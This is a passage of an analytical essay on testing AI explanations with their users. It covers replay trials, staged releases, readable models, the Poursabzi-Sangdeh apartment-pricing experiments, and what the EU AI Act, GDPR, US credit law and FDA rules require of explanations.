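The calculation fits these results fairly well. Without explanations, people's judgements about fake reviews contained only about a fifth of the value an ideal user could get from the text, so there was plenty of room to improve. For the book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations contained little that people's own judgements had missed. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the lack of benefit. That is plausible, but they already knew both experiments' results. Researchers should next publish such predictions before a trial.

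The method cannot predict what real users will do with an explanation. Random highlighting helped people almost as much as real highlighting, although it contains no information about how the model works. Perhaps it made them read more carefully.

The method also cannot detect harm. It assumes an ideal user who ignores anything useless, so the calculated value of an explanation never falls below zero. But real people became about two points less accurate on beer reviews when they saw reasons for both possible answers (95% interval 1 to 3 points). The calculation would therefore not help a hospital worried about over-reliance.

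The limit of 0.62 can also be wrong. Every X-ray is unique, so software that treated each one separately would memorise the diagnoses. To prevent this, the method groups similar cases, which discards details that a radiologist might use. Guo and colleagues say that a trial should show people the grouped information too, or the limit may not hold, but few hospitals would agree to that. A doctor may also have information about the patient that the model lacks, although the method can partly correct for this by adding her decisions to the ideal user's information.

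Guo and colleagues' biopsy results showed a theoretic value of about 0.12 and roughly the same human-complementary value. Another weakness of these results is that the "human" decisions came from a program that applied rules to radiology reports. A hospital would need decisions from its own doctors, which it could collect in a small pilot without explanations.

A low value is therefore a good reason to cancel a trial, and usually to drop the explanation too, but a high value only justifies running the trial.

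### Testing before deployment

Testing an explanation in real use seems to require deploying it before it has been tested. This objection is partly right, because experiments on past cases can't reproduce the pressure and feedback of ordinary work. But a hospital can expose patients to an explanation gradually, and two useful stages of testing don't expose patients to it at all.

In a replay, professionals decide past cases whose outcomes are known. The hospital draws cases in their natural proportions and adds a separate set in which the model was wrong. It randomly assigns each case to be shown with the model's score alone or with the score and an explanation. Every professional works with both versions, in varying order. The hospital can drop a clearly harmful explanation at this point.

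In silent running, the system processes new cases as they arrive while staff work as usual without seeing its output. The hospital can then measure how often the model is wrong about current patients and whether the explanation appears in time to be useful. It can't measure how the explanation affects decisions, because nobody has seen it. To get some idea of that, the hospital can ask doctors to reopen a few cases after recording their decisions and say whether the explanation would have changed what they decided. The hospital also needs a rule for telling the doctor promptly if the hidden output points to a missed tumour.

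In a staged release, the hospital shows the explanation for a small, random share of live cases, and a second doctor checks those decisions. The hospital expands the share only if the results stay within limits it set in advance.

For example, suppose doctors who see only the score accept wrong advice half the time. The hospital examines the first 40 cases in which doctors saw an explanation of wrong advice, and stops the release if they accepted it in 27 or more. This rule would stop the release about 2% of the time by chance if the explanation made no difference, and about 70% of the time if it raised acceptance to 70%. If the model is right 80% of the time, collecting those 40 cases takes about 200 patients.

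A harmful explanation would still get past that check three times in ten, so later stages need their own checks. The hospital should also set the dates of the checks in advance, because looking at the results every day makes a false alarm much more likely.

The apparent circle therefore changes the order of testing, but explanations still need to be tested. An organisation can reasonably start using an explanation before the final test ends, provided that the use is part of the test.

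### Models that change before the trial ends

A company that retrains its fraud model every month would replace the model before the five-week trial described earlier ended, so the results would always apply to an old version. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describes mismatched timelines that are a milder form of the same problem.

People respond to what is on the screen, though, and an update may change very little of it. The company can keep the cases from its first test, run each new version on them, and count how many now show different advice or reasons. If only 5% of screens change and people treat the others as before, accuracy on those cases can't change by more than five percentage points. With 900 stored cases, analysts would need to review only 45 again.

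This shortcut fails for a language model that words its reasons differently every time, because nearly every screen changes. In that case, the company would need to test a fresh sample regularly. The shortcut also fails if a few bad mistakes make analysts distrust the screens that stayed the same.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version that alters few screens | A replay of the altered cases |
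| The type, wording or layout of the explanation | A full replay with a score-only group |
| The users, such as junior doctors instead of specialists | A replay with the new users |
| The model's accuracy, overall or for one group of patients | A test of how often users accept wrong advice |
| Nothing, after several months of use | A small live comparison with the score alone |

The last row allows for changes in habit. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, one fraud analyst said they would review orders faster if they came to trust the explanations. That would save time, but the analyst might also check less, even with no change to the model's code.

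Frequent updates are a good argument against a single large trial before launch, but hardly a reason to skip testing. A company that can afford to retrain a model every month can probably afford to show analysts 45 orders.

### Results from another site

A hospital might object to paying for a trial when the result may not apply elsewhere. In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, the skin-lesion AI was clearly less accurate on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data.

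Even if staff everywhere reacted the same way, such a difference could reverse the effect of an explanation. An explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily helps where the model is usually right and does harm where it is usually wrong.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason for more local testing. It is also a reason against buying a system because its explanations worked in another hospital, and against treating one national trial as permanent approval.

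Hospitals can build on each other's tests. If the first hospital reports separately how often its doctors accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, a second hospital can measure the model's accuracy through silent running and estimate the effect on its own patients. It could not make that estimate from a published figure for overall accuracy. It can then run a smaller replay to check that its doctors react similarly.

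### The cost of waiting

The most sympathetic objection is that a useful tool helps nobody while it waits for a trial. A reader of Hullman's article made a credible case that doctors who are responsible for their decisions may sensibly refuse to follow an AI they can't question. An explanation could then be worthwhile because it gets them to use the AI at all, even if it doesn't improve the decisions of doctors who already use it.

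That is a claim about behaviour, so a trial can test it by counting how often doctors open the tool with and without explanations. If almost nobody uses the score alone, the fair comparison is between the AI with explanations and no AI.

In most other cases, the organisation can introduce the model's score and delay only the explanation, if the score has passed its own tests. This was the better order for the fraud analysts, because their speed came from the score. Organisations also need evidence that an explanation is useful. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from providing explanations.

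The two possible mistakes also differ in how long they last. A service that makes 900 decisions a month might run a two-month trial in which half the cases have the explanation. If the explanation would raise accuracy by five points, the trial results in 45 fewer correct decisions than using it in every case. If the service skips the trial and the explanation lowers accuracy by five points, it causes 45 more wrong decisions every month until somebody notices, which could take years without a comparison group.

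Waiting is harder to defend when the trial would take years, or when people have no acceptable alternative in the meantime. A staged release is then better than withholding the explanation, because some patients could benefit immediately while the hospital learns whether the explanation helps.

### When a full trial is out of reach

A conclusive local trial is sometimes too burdensome to require. No hospital should have to spend 17 years collecting cases of a rare disease. A lender with two credit officers can't produce reliable evidence about how credit officers respond to a chart.

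Organisations with few cases can share the work of testing. Twenty hospitals with two suitable patients a week each would collect 1,800 cases in 45 weeks. A company that sells the same lending software to 50 small lenders is better placed to organise a test than any of its customers, and it has the most to gain from a good result.

Where even that is impossible, a replay of 200 cases per group can detect a change of ten points or more. The hospital would have to accept that it might miss a smaller harm, and the supplier should not claim that the explanation improves diagnosis. If Guo and colleagues' calculation also shows little room for improvement, the hospital has no good reason to add the explanation for the doctors' benefit.

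## Whether accurate or simple models make the tests unnecessary

A hospital that can't afford to test an explanation might ask whether it needs the explanation at all. Some critics would spend the money proving that the model is accurate, and others would replace the model with one simple enough for doctors to understand. Most explanations may also never reach a doctor, because developers use them to fix models.

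### Proven accuracy instead of reasons

In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it steadies mood. Evidence that patients get better justifies the prescription. London added that medicine has a poor record with treatments that made sense in theory, so he would ask for proof that a model is accurate before asking for an explanation of how it works.

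Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They doubted that current methods could explain a decision about an individual patient, because a heat map shows which part of a scan mattered to the model but not whether the model used it sensibly. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they accepted that explanations could help developers check a model. The *JAMA* trial later gave their doubts some support, because heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models.

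These are good arguments against requiring explanations, but they don't justify showing doctors untested ones. A hospital that agreed with London would show the model's score alone, so it would have no explanation to test. The disagreement is therefore about whether a score with proven accuracy is enough.

Accuracy may be enough when no one intervenes between the model's output and the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim include aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation, although a mistake could kill hundreds of people. They say the system computes its output without human intervention and that engineers have studied the problem well.

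When a doctor can overrule a pneumonia model, the model's proven accuracy doesn't determine how many of the final decisions are correct. Suppose the model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the doctor overrules it 12 times on a yes-or-no decision. If the model was wrong in four of those 12 cases, she ends up with 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 correct decisions. If it was wrong in eight, she ends up with 90 + 8 − 4 = 94.

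A drug trial would detect a difference like this because it measures what happens to patients in practice, including when they miss doses. The equivalent for the model is a trial of doctors using it, whereas measuring its accuracy on stored cases is closer to a laboratory test. If the doctors' screen includes an explanation, testing the system therefore means testing the explanation too, with a comparison group of doctors who see only the score.

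### New patients and wrong files

Proof of accuracy also applies only to patients like those in the study. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, even if patients respond differently, but a model can learn patterns that depend on how the hospital that supplied its data treats patients. The pneumonia model's low estimates for asthmatic patients could be dangerously wrong in a hospital that stopped sending them straight to intensive care. Outcome figures would show the problem only after patients had been harmed, but someone who had seen the model's asthma term could have predicted it.

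This is a reason for someone to examine the model's internal workings, though not necessarily the doctor on the ward. Orgad and colleagues cite two projects from 2025. Huang and colleagues used a model's internal workings to detect failures on inputs unlike its training data, and Li and colleagues used them to predict errors on new kinds of data. A hospital could use such methods to send doubtful cases to a specialist without giving the specialist an explanation. It could test the methods by counting how many of the model's mistakes they catch at a new site, and a supporter of London's argument could accept that test.

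Average accuracy is least helpful to a person who thinks the model is wrong about her. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a file is

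1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Most such errors may be harmless, but Rudin reports that some have affected bail decisions. A defendant whose file lists a conviction she never had can't find the error by reading a study of the tool's accuracy. She needs to know which facts counted against her, even if the law gives her no right to reasons.

Those reasons also have to be true of the model. Rudin warns that an explanation can match a model's predictions closely while using different facts. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so software could attribute a prediction to the defendant's race even if the model never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. ProPublica had built a simpler model to imitate COMPAS, and the race term was in that simpler model.

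### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using readable models in high-stakes work instead of explaining unreadable ones. A readable model needs no separate explanation, so there is no second model that could misrepresent it.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, at least for data that arrive as a table of meaningful facts. She says a three-rule model based on facts such as age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, then finding and correcting faults in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

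Rudin's examples are persuasive for loan files and criminal records, but less so for scans and free text, where deep learning has its largest advantage. She argues that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy. But nobody can read a large language model the way a credit officer can read three rules.

Researchers have more recently tried to make parts of such systems readable. Orgad and colleagues describe models that first convert an input into concepts people have defined, so that an expert can inspect and correct them. They also describe a 2025 system by Prenosil and colleagues that extracts clinical data with GPT-4 and rule-based software. Orgad and colleagues say its transparency lets radiologists use it confidently while keeping oversight. However, in several experiments people became more confident without making better decisions.

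Rudin also goes too far in arguing that post-hoc explanations must be wrong because an explanation that matched the model completely would *be* the model. An explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "Late payments raised this estimate" can be true of a model with 500 inputs. Her warning applies best when people take an explanation for more than a partial description, as when they mistake an imitation model for the original.

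### What people did with a readable model

If Rudin is right about faithfulness, a bank that uses a readable model can skip the automated faithfulness scores. It may still need the tests with people, depending on what they do with such a model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, and recorded their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model used two facts:

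price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw these facts and the price the model predicted from them. The only difference was that some participants also saw the weights in the formula.

The table gives average results for ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, from the final version of the paper (2021).

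| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
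| No model | | | $331,000 |

People were much better at guessing what price the simple, visible model would predict, so it clearly succeeded by the standard of forward simulation. But they did not follow it more closely than the hidden model with eight facts, although doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. Every version of the model cut their error by roughly $100,000, and showing the weights did not reduce it further.

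The last apartments in the test were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Two of those bathrooms account for $700,000. A person should notice that they make little sense in such a small apartment and lower the estimate. Participants who could see the weights lowered the estimate less than those who could not (*p* = 0.003). The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which repeated the first with prices closer to the US average.

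The effect was modest. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who couldn't see the model's weights had corrected the model more would be about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. With no effect, it would be 50%. These estimates are based on the published test statistics and assume roughly bell-shaped results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The other two experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them significantly worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment.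 For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the disadvantage was about half as large as without the warning and could have been due to chance.

The team suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. A bank could try all three cheaply. But the participants were lay people judging apartments with one kind of model, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once. So the results don't show that readable models generally make professionals worse at catching mistakes.

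### Rudin's likely reply

Rudin could reply that the visible model still gave people a true account of how it worked, which a post-hoc explanation might not have done. The researchers themselves used this account to design the strange apartments. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they write that designing these apartments would have been harder with a black box.

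She could also say that the right response to a $700,000 mistake over bathrooms is to fix the model, as her team fixed its data in New York, rather than hope that a buyer notices. She might even deny that this was a good readable model. By her definition, the form of such a model makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the field, and a formula that ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms arguably does neither.

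This is a strong reply about how to build models. But the researchers who used the weights to find the model's faults had time to study them. Seeing the weights helped participants predict the two-fact model's output but did not make their own price estimates more accurate. Rudin's definition also leaves open how to establish that a model is "useful to someone," which is a claim about people. A lender can prefer a readable model because it is easier to check and correct, and still need to find out whether credit officers should see the formula. A fair test would compare officers who see it with officers who use the same model with its workings hidden.

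### Explanations for developers

For a 2020 paper, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from some 30 organisations about how they used explanations. Most of the explanations went to machine-learning engineers debugging a model, rather than to the people it affected. Developers now use newer techniques in this way too. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed a Claude model's internal activity during a safety audit in 2025.

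If an explanation is for engineers, testing it on doctors makes little sense, but engineers can misread charts too. For another 2020 paper, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

One of the tools was SHAP, and the other displayed generalised additive models, the readable kind that had revealed the asthma pattern. Kaur and colleagues' findings therefore also weaken Rudin's argument, because specialists can misread an accurate display of a readable model. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 2026 survey suggests that the problem persists, since many respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

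A debugging tool needs a test of debugging. Researchers can plant known faults in some models, such as mislabelled training data, leave others sound, and ask developers which ones they would release. The sound models matter, as this invented result shows:

| | Faulty models flagged (of 20) | Sound models flagged (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation charts | 16 | 10 | 26 |
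| With ordinary debugging tools | 12 | 3 | 29 |

Developers who used the charts found four more faults but also wrongly flagged seven more sound models. A test with only faulty models would not have shown these false alarms, so the charts would have seemed better. Using the charts could still be worthwhile if a missed fault might kill a patient and a false alarm takes up an afternoon.

Ordinary tools such as prompting and further training matter just as much. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 comparison of ways to steer a language model's behaviour, in which these tools often beat methods based on the model's internal workings.

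When an explanation guides a change to the model, as in the robot-learning project, the main test is how well the changed model performs. Orgad and colleagues would also check that the change leaves unrelated abilities intact and that the finding holds in other versions of the model.

Explanations made for developers can also reach other people. Orgad and colleagues recommend sharing explanations between roles, because a clinician's complaint about an unreliable explanation may help an engineer find a fault. Data scientists use SHAP to inspect models, and the fraud analysts saw SHAP explanations beside their orders. Even if SHAP had helped data scientists debug the model, that would not have shown that the explanations helped the analysts. An explanation used for more than one purpose therefore needs to be tested for each of them.

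| Purpose of the explanation | Test it needs | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Help a professional decide a case | Decisions in real work, reported separately for right and wrong advice | The model's output alone |
| Show a professional how a readable model works | The same test of decisions | The same model with its workings hidden |
| Give reasons to the person affected | A check that the reasons drove the output, then a test of whether people can use them to spot a wrong fact in a file | A notice that gives only the decision |
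| Help a developer find faults | Planted faults mixed with sound models | Ordinary debugging tools |
| Guide a change to the model | The changed model's performance, including on tasks the change should not affect | Ordinary retraining or prompting |
| Warn that a case is beyond the model | The share of mistakes it flags at a new site, and its false alarms | The model's own confidence score |

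## What laws and regulators require

A bank may have to give a rejected applicant reasons even if no study shows that the reasons help anyone. The table compares the laws, as of October 2026, on whether someone must give an explanation and whether anyone must show that it works for the person who reads it.

| Rule | Must someone give an explanation? | Must anyone show that it works for its reader? |
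|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Suppliers must enable users to interpret high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific test with users |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, to people harmed by certain decisions, formally since August 2026 | No |
| EU data-protection law | Yes, for decisions that computers make alone | No test, but the person must be able to understand it |
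| US credit law | Yes, the main reasons for a refusal | No |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Only if the maker wants the exemption | No |
| US medical-device review | No general duty | Yes, where a user's mistake could cause serious harm |

The strictest version of the claim, that the law should forbid untested explanations, therefore has little support in current law outside medical devices.

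### The AI Act and the professional user

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, hiring and education, while Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The credit entry in Annex III excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so the duties below would not normally protect a fraud analyst from an untested explanation.

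The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for a bank, hospital or other deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be comprehensible to the deployer, but they have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore argue that a risk score without an explanation is enough if the instructions are good.

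*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The supplier must enable them to interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and remain aware of automation bias, which explanations made worse in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that suppliers will try to meet this last duty with a simple notice, such as a line on the screen telling doctors that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make over-reliance less likely. They also point out that the duty falls on the supplier, although the hospital or bank controls many causes of over-reliance, such as workload and training. Measures against automation bias can also make users distrust a system so much that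 they reject its good advice.

A test that separately reports how often users accept right and wrong advice would detect both problems. Article 9 of the Act comes closest to requiring one. It says suppliers must test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably argue that they must provide evidence gathered from users. But the Act doesn't say how much or what kind of evidence is enough, and many suppliers will presumably offer whatever evidence is cheapest to produce.

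Technical standards could settle whether AI explanations must be tested with people. The European standard on transparency and human oversight was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. A standard that also told suppliers what to measure would be even more useful, because a company can cite research without testing its own product.

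None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore install a scoring model in November 2027 and, if it kept the model unchanged, never have to comply with these articles for that model.

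### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

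A refused loan applicant would often qualify, but a patient whose doctor used an AI diagnostic tool usually would not, because such tools normally count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers medical devices.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on this right yet. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left that date unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the exemption for older systems is worded to cover the whole Act. A bank could use either point to argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its scoring model. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

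*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sensible reading of "meaningful", but Article 86 does not say so explicitly or require evidence that explanations have this effect.

The right also applies only where no other EU law already provides it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because data-protection law contains an equivalent right. Article 86 could still matter when a credit officer uses a score but really decides on the loan herself, since the data-protection right mainly concerns decisions that computers make alone.

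### What a meaningful explanation must contain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company can't always avoid this duty by leaving the final decision to someone else. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

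The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses what the information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

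An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it.

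The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Feature attributions such as "income +7, late payments +23" would not give an applicant that information.

A company also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

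The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A company could breach the ruling if it gives people reasons taken from a simpler imitation of its model and the imitation relies on different facts. The explanation must also be intelligible to the person who receives it. According to the Court, the information is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

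However, the Court did not require companies to test their explanations with people. A judge may decide whether a notice is intelligible by reading it, but judges are better than most people at reading difficult documents. Evidence of whether ordinary customers understood the notice would be a better guide.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the minimum score.

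The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons for denying a loan is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that the lender must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can therefore comply by citing her late payments without saying how many fewer would have got her the loan.

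The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both sets may be true, but one may be much more useful to someone planning to apply again.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in two circulars how these rules apply to AI. In the first, from May 2022, it said that a lender can't avoid giving specific reasons by using a model too complex to explain. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations. In the second, from September 2023, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form that didn't reflect the real one.

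The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. Withdrawal would remove the explicit warning about post-hoc explanations, but lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the statute and the regulation require them. Even that warning calls for testing whether explanations are faithful to the model, rather than testing them with applicants.

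### Medical devices and the nearest thing to a required user test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects makers of medical devices to test them with users if a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Under its 2016 guidance on human factors, the maker should watch intended users carry out the critical tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients. If anyone makes a mistake, the maker should investigate why, partly by asking the user. The guidance isn't binding, but makers are legally required to check that a device meets its users' needs.

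Interpreting a heat map correctly could be one of those critical tasks for an AI that reads X-rays. Fifteen radiologists would be enough to reveal a common misreading. If 20% of radiologists misread the map in some way, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

A misreading that affects 5% of users has only a 54% chance of appearing in the FDA's test. The test is also designed to find mistakes in using a device, so it doesn't need a comparison group that sees the AI's score without an explanation. A device could therefore pass even if doctors would diagnose better without its explanations. The FDA has shown that a regulator can require a user test, but a test of explanations would need a comparison group and usually more people.

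Some software is exempt from medical device regulation partly because it gives reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so an X-ray heat map stays under the device rules.

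The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency said it would also not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The exemption relies on doctors' ability to review the reasons as a safeguard, but doctors may not review them or may miss a fault. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians became much less accurate with biased models even when they could see the models' heat maps. That trial used X-rays, which the exemption excludes, but there is no obvious reason to assume doctors read other explanations more critically. Lawmakers could reasonably make the exemption depend on a replay showing that doctors reject wrong recommendations more often with the reasons than without them.

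### Reasons owed whether or not they improve decisions

A practitioner could object that testing is irrelevant when the law requires reasons, because a bank must send them to refused applicants regardless of any trial result. Many people would also say that someone refused a home loan deserves a true explanation, even if she can't use it.

This is a good argument against making the duty depend on better lending decisions, but it doesn't show that any true notice is enough. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses on an Austrian ministry's website, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. If the law requires reasons so that people can use their rights, tests should check whether the reasons enable them to do so.

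| Outcome | What the bank could ask people to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Say which facts counted against the applicant | They name facts the model did not use |
| Correction | Compare the notice with a file containing a planted mistake | They miss a mistake that affected the decision |
| Contesting | Read notices for justified and unjustified refusals, and say which they would challenge and how | They accept both equally often, or don't know whom to contact |

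The unjustified refusals are important because a plausible reason might persuade applicants to give up a good case. A test with only justified refusals would miss this form of over-reliance.

Such a test is much cheaper than a trial with doctors because the intended readers are members of the public. Suppose 30% of people find the planted mistake using the bank's current notice, and the bank wants to know whether a new version raises this to 45%. It needs about 160 people per group, according to the formula used earlier for the cost of a test. If each person spends 20 minutes on the task and is paid $15 an hour, the test takes about 107 hours of their time and costs about $1,600, not including the work of designing and running it.

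The bank should also test the notice in real use, because volunteers may read it more calmly than someone who has just been refused a mortgage. It can't lawfully withhold the required reasons from a comparison group, but it can randomly send refused applicants one of two lawful versions and compare how many people in each group report mistakes that turn out to be real. Total complaints would be a poor measure, because a clearer notice could reduce complaints about justified refusals while increasing complaints about unjustified ones.
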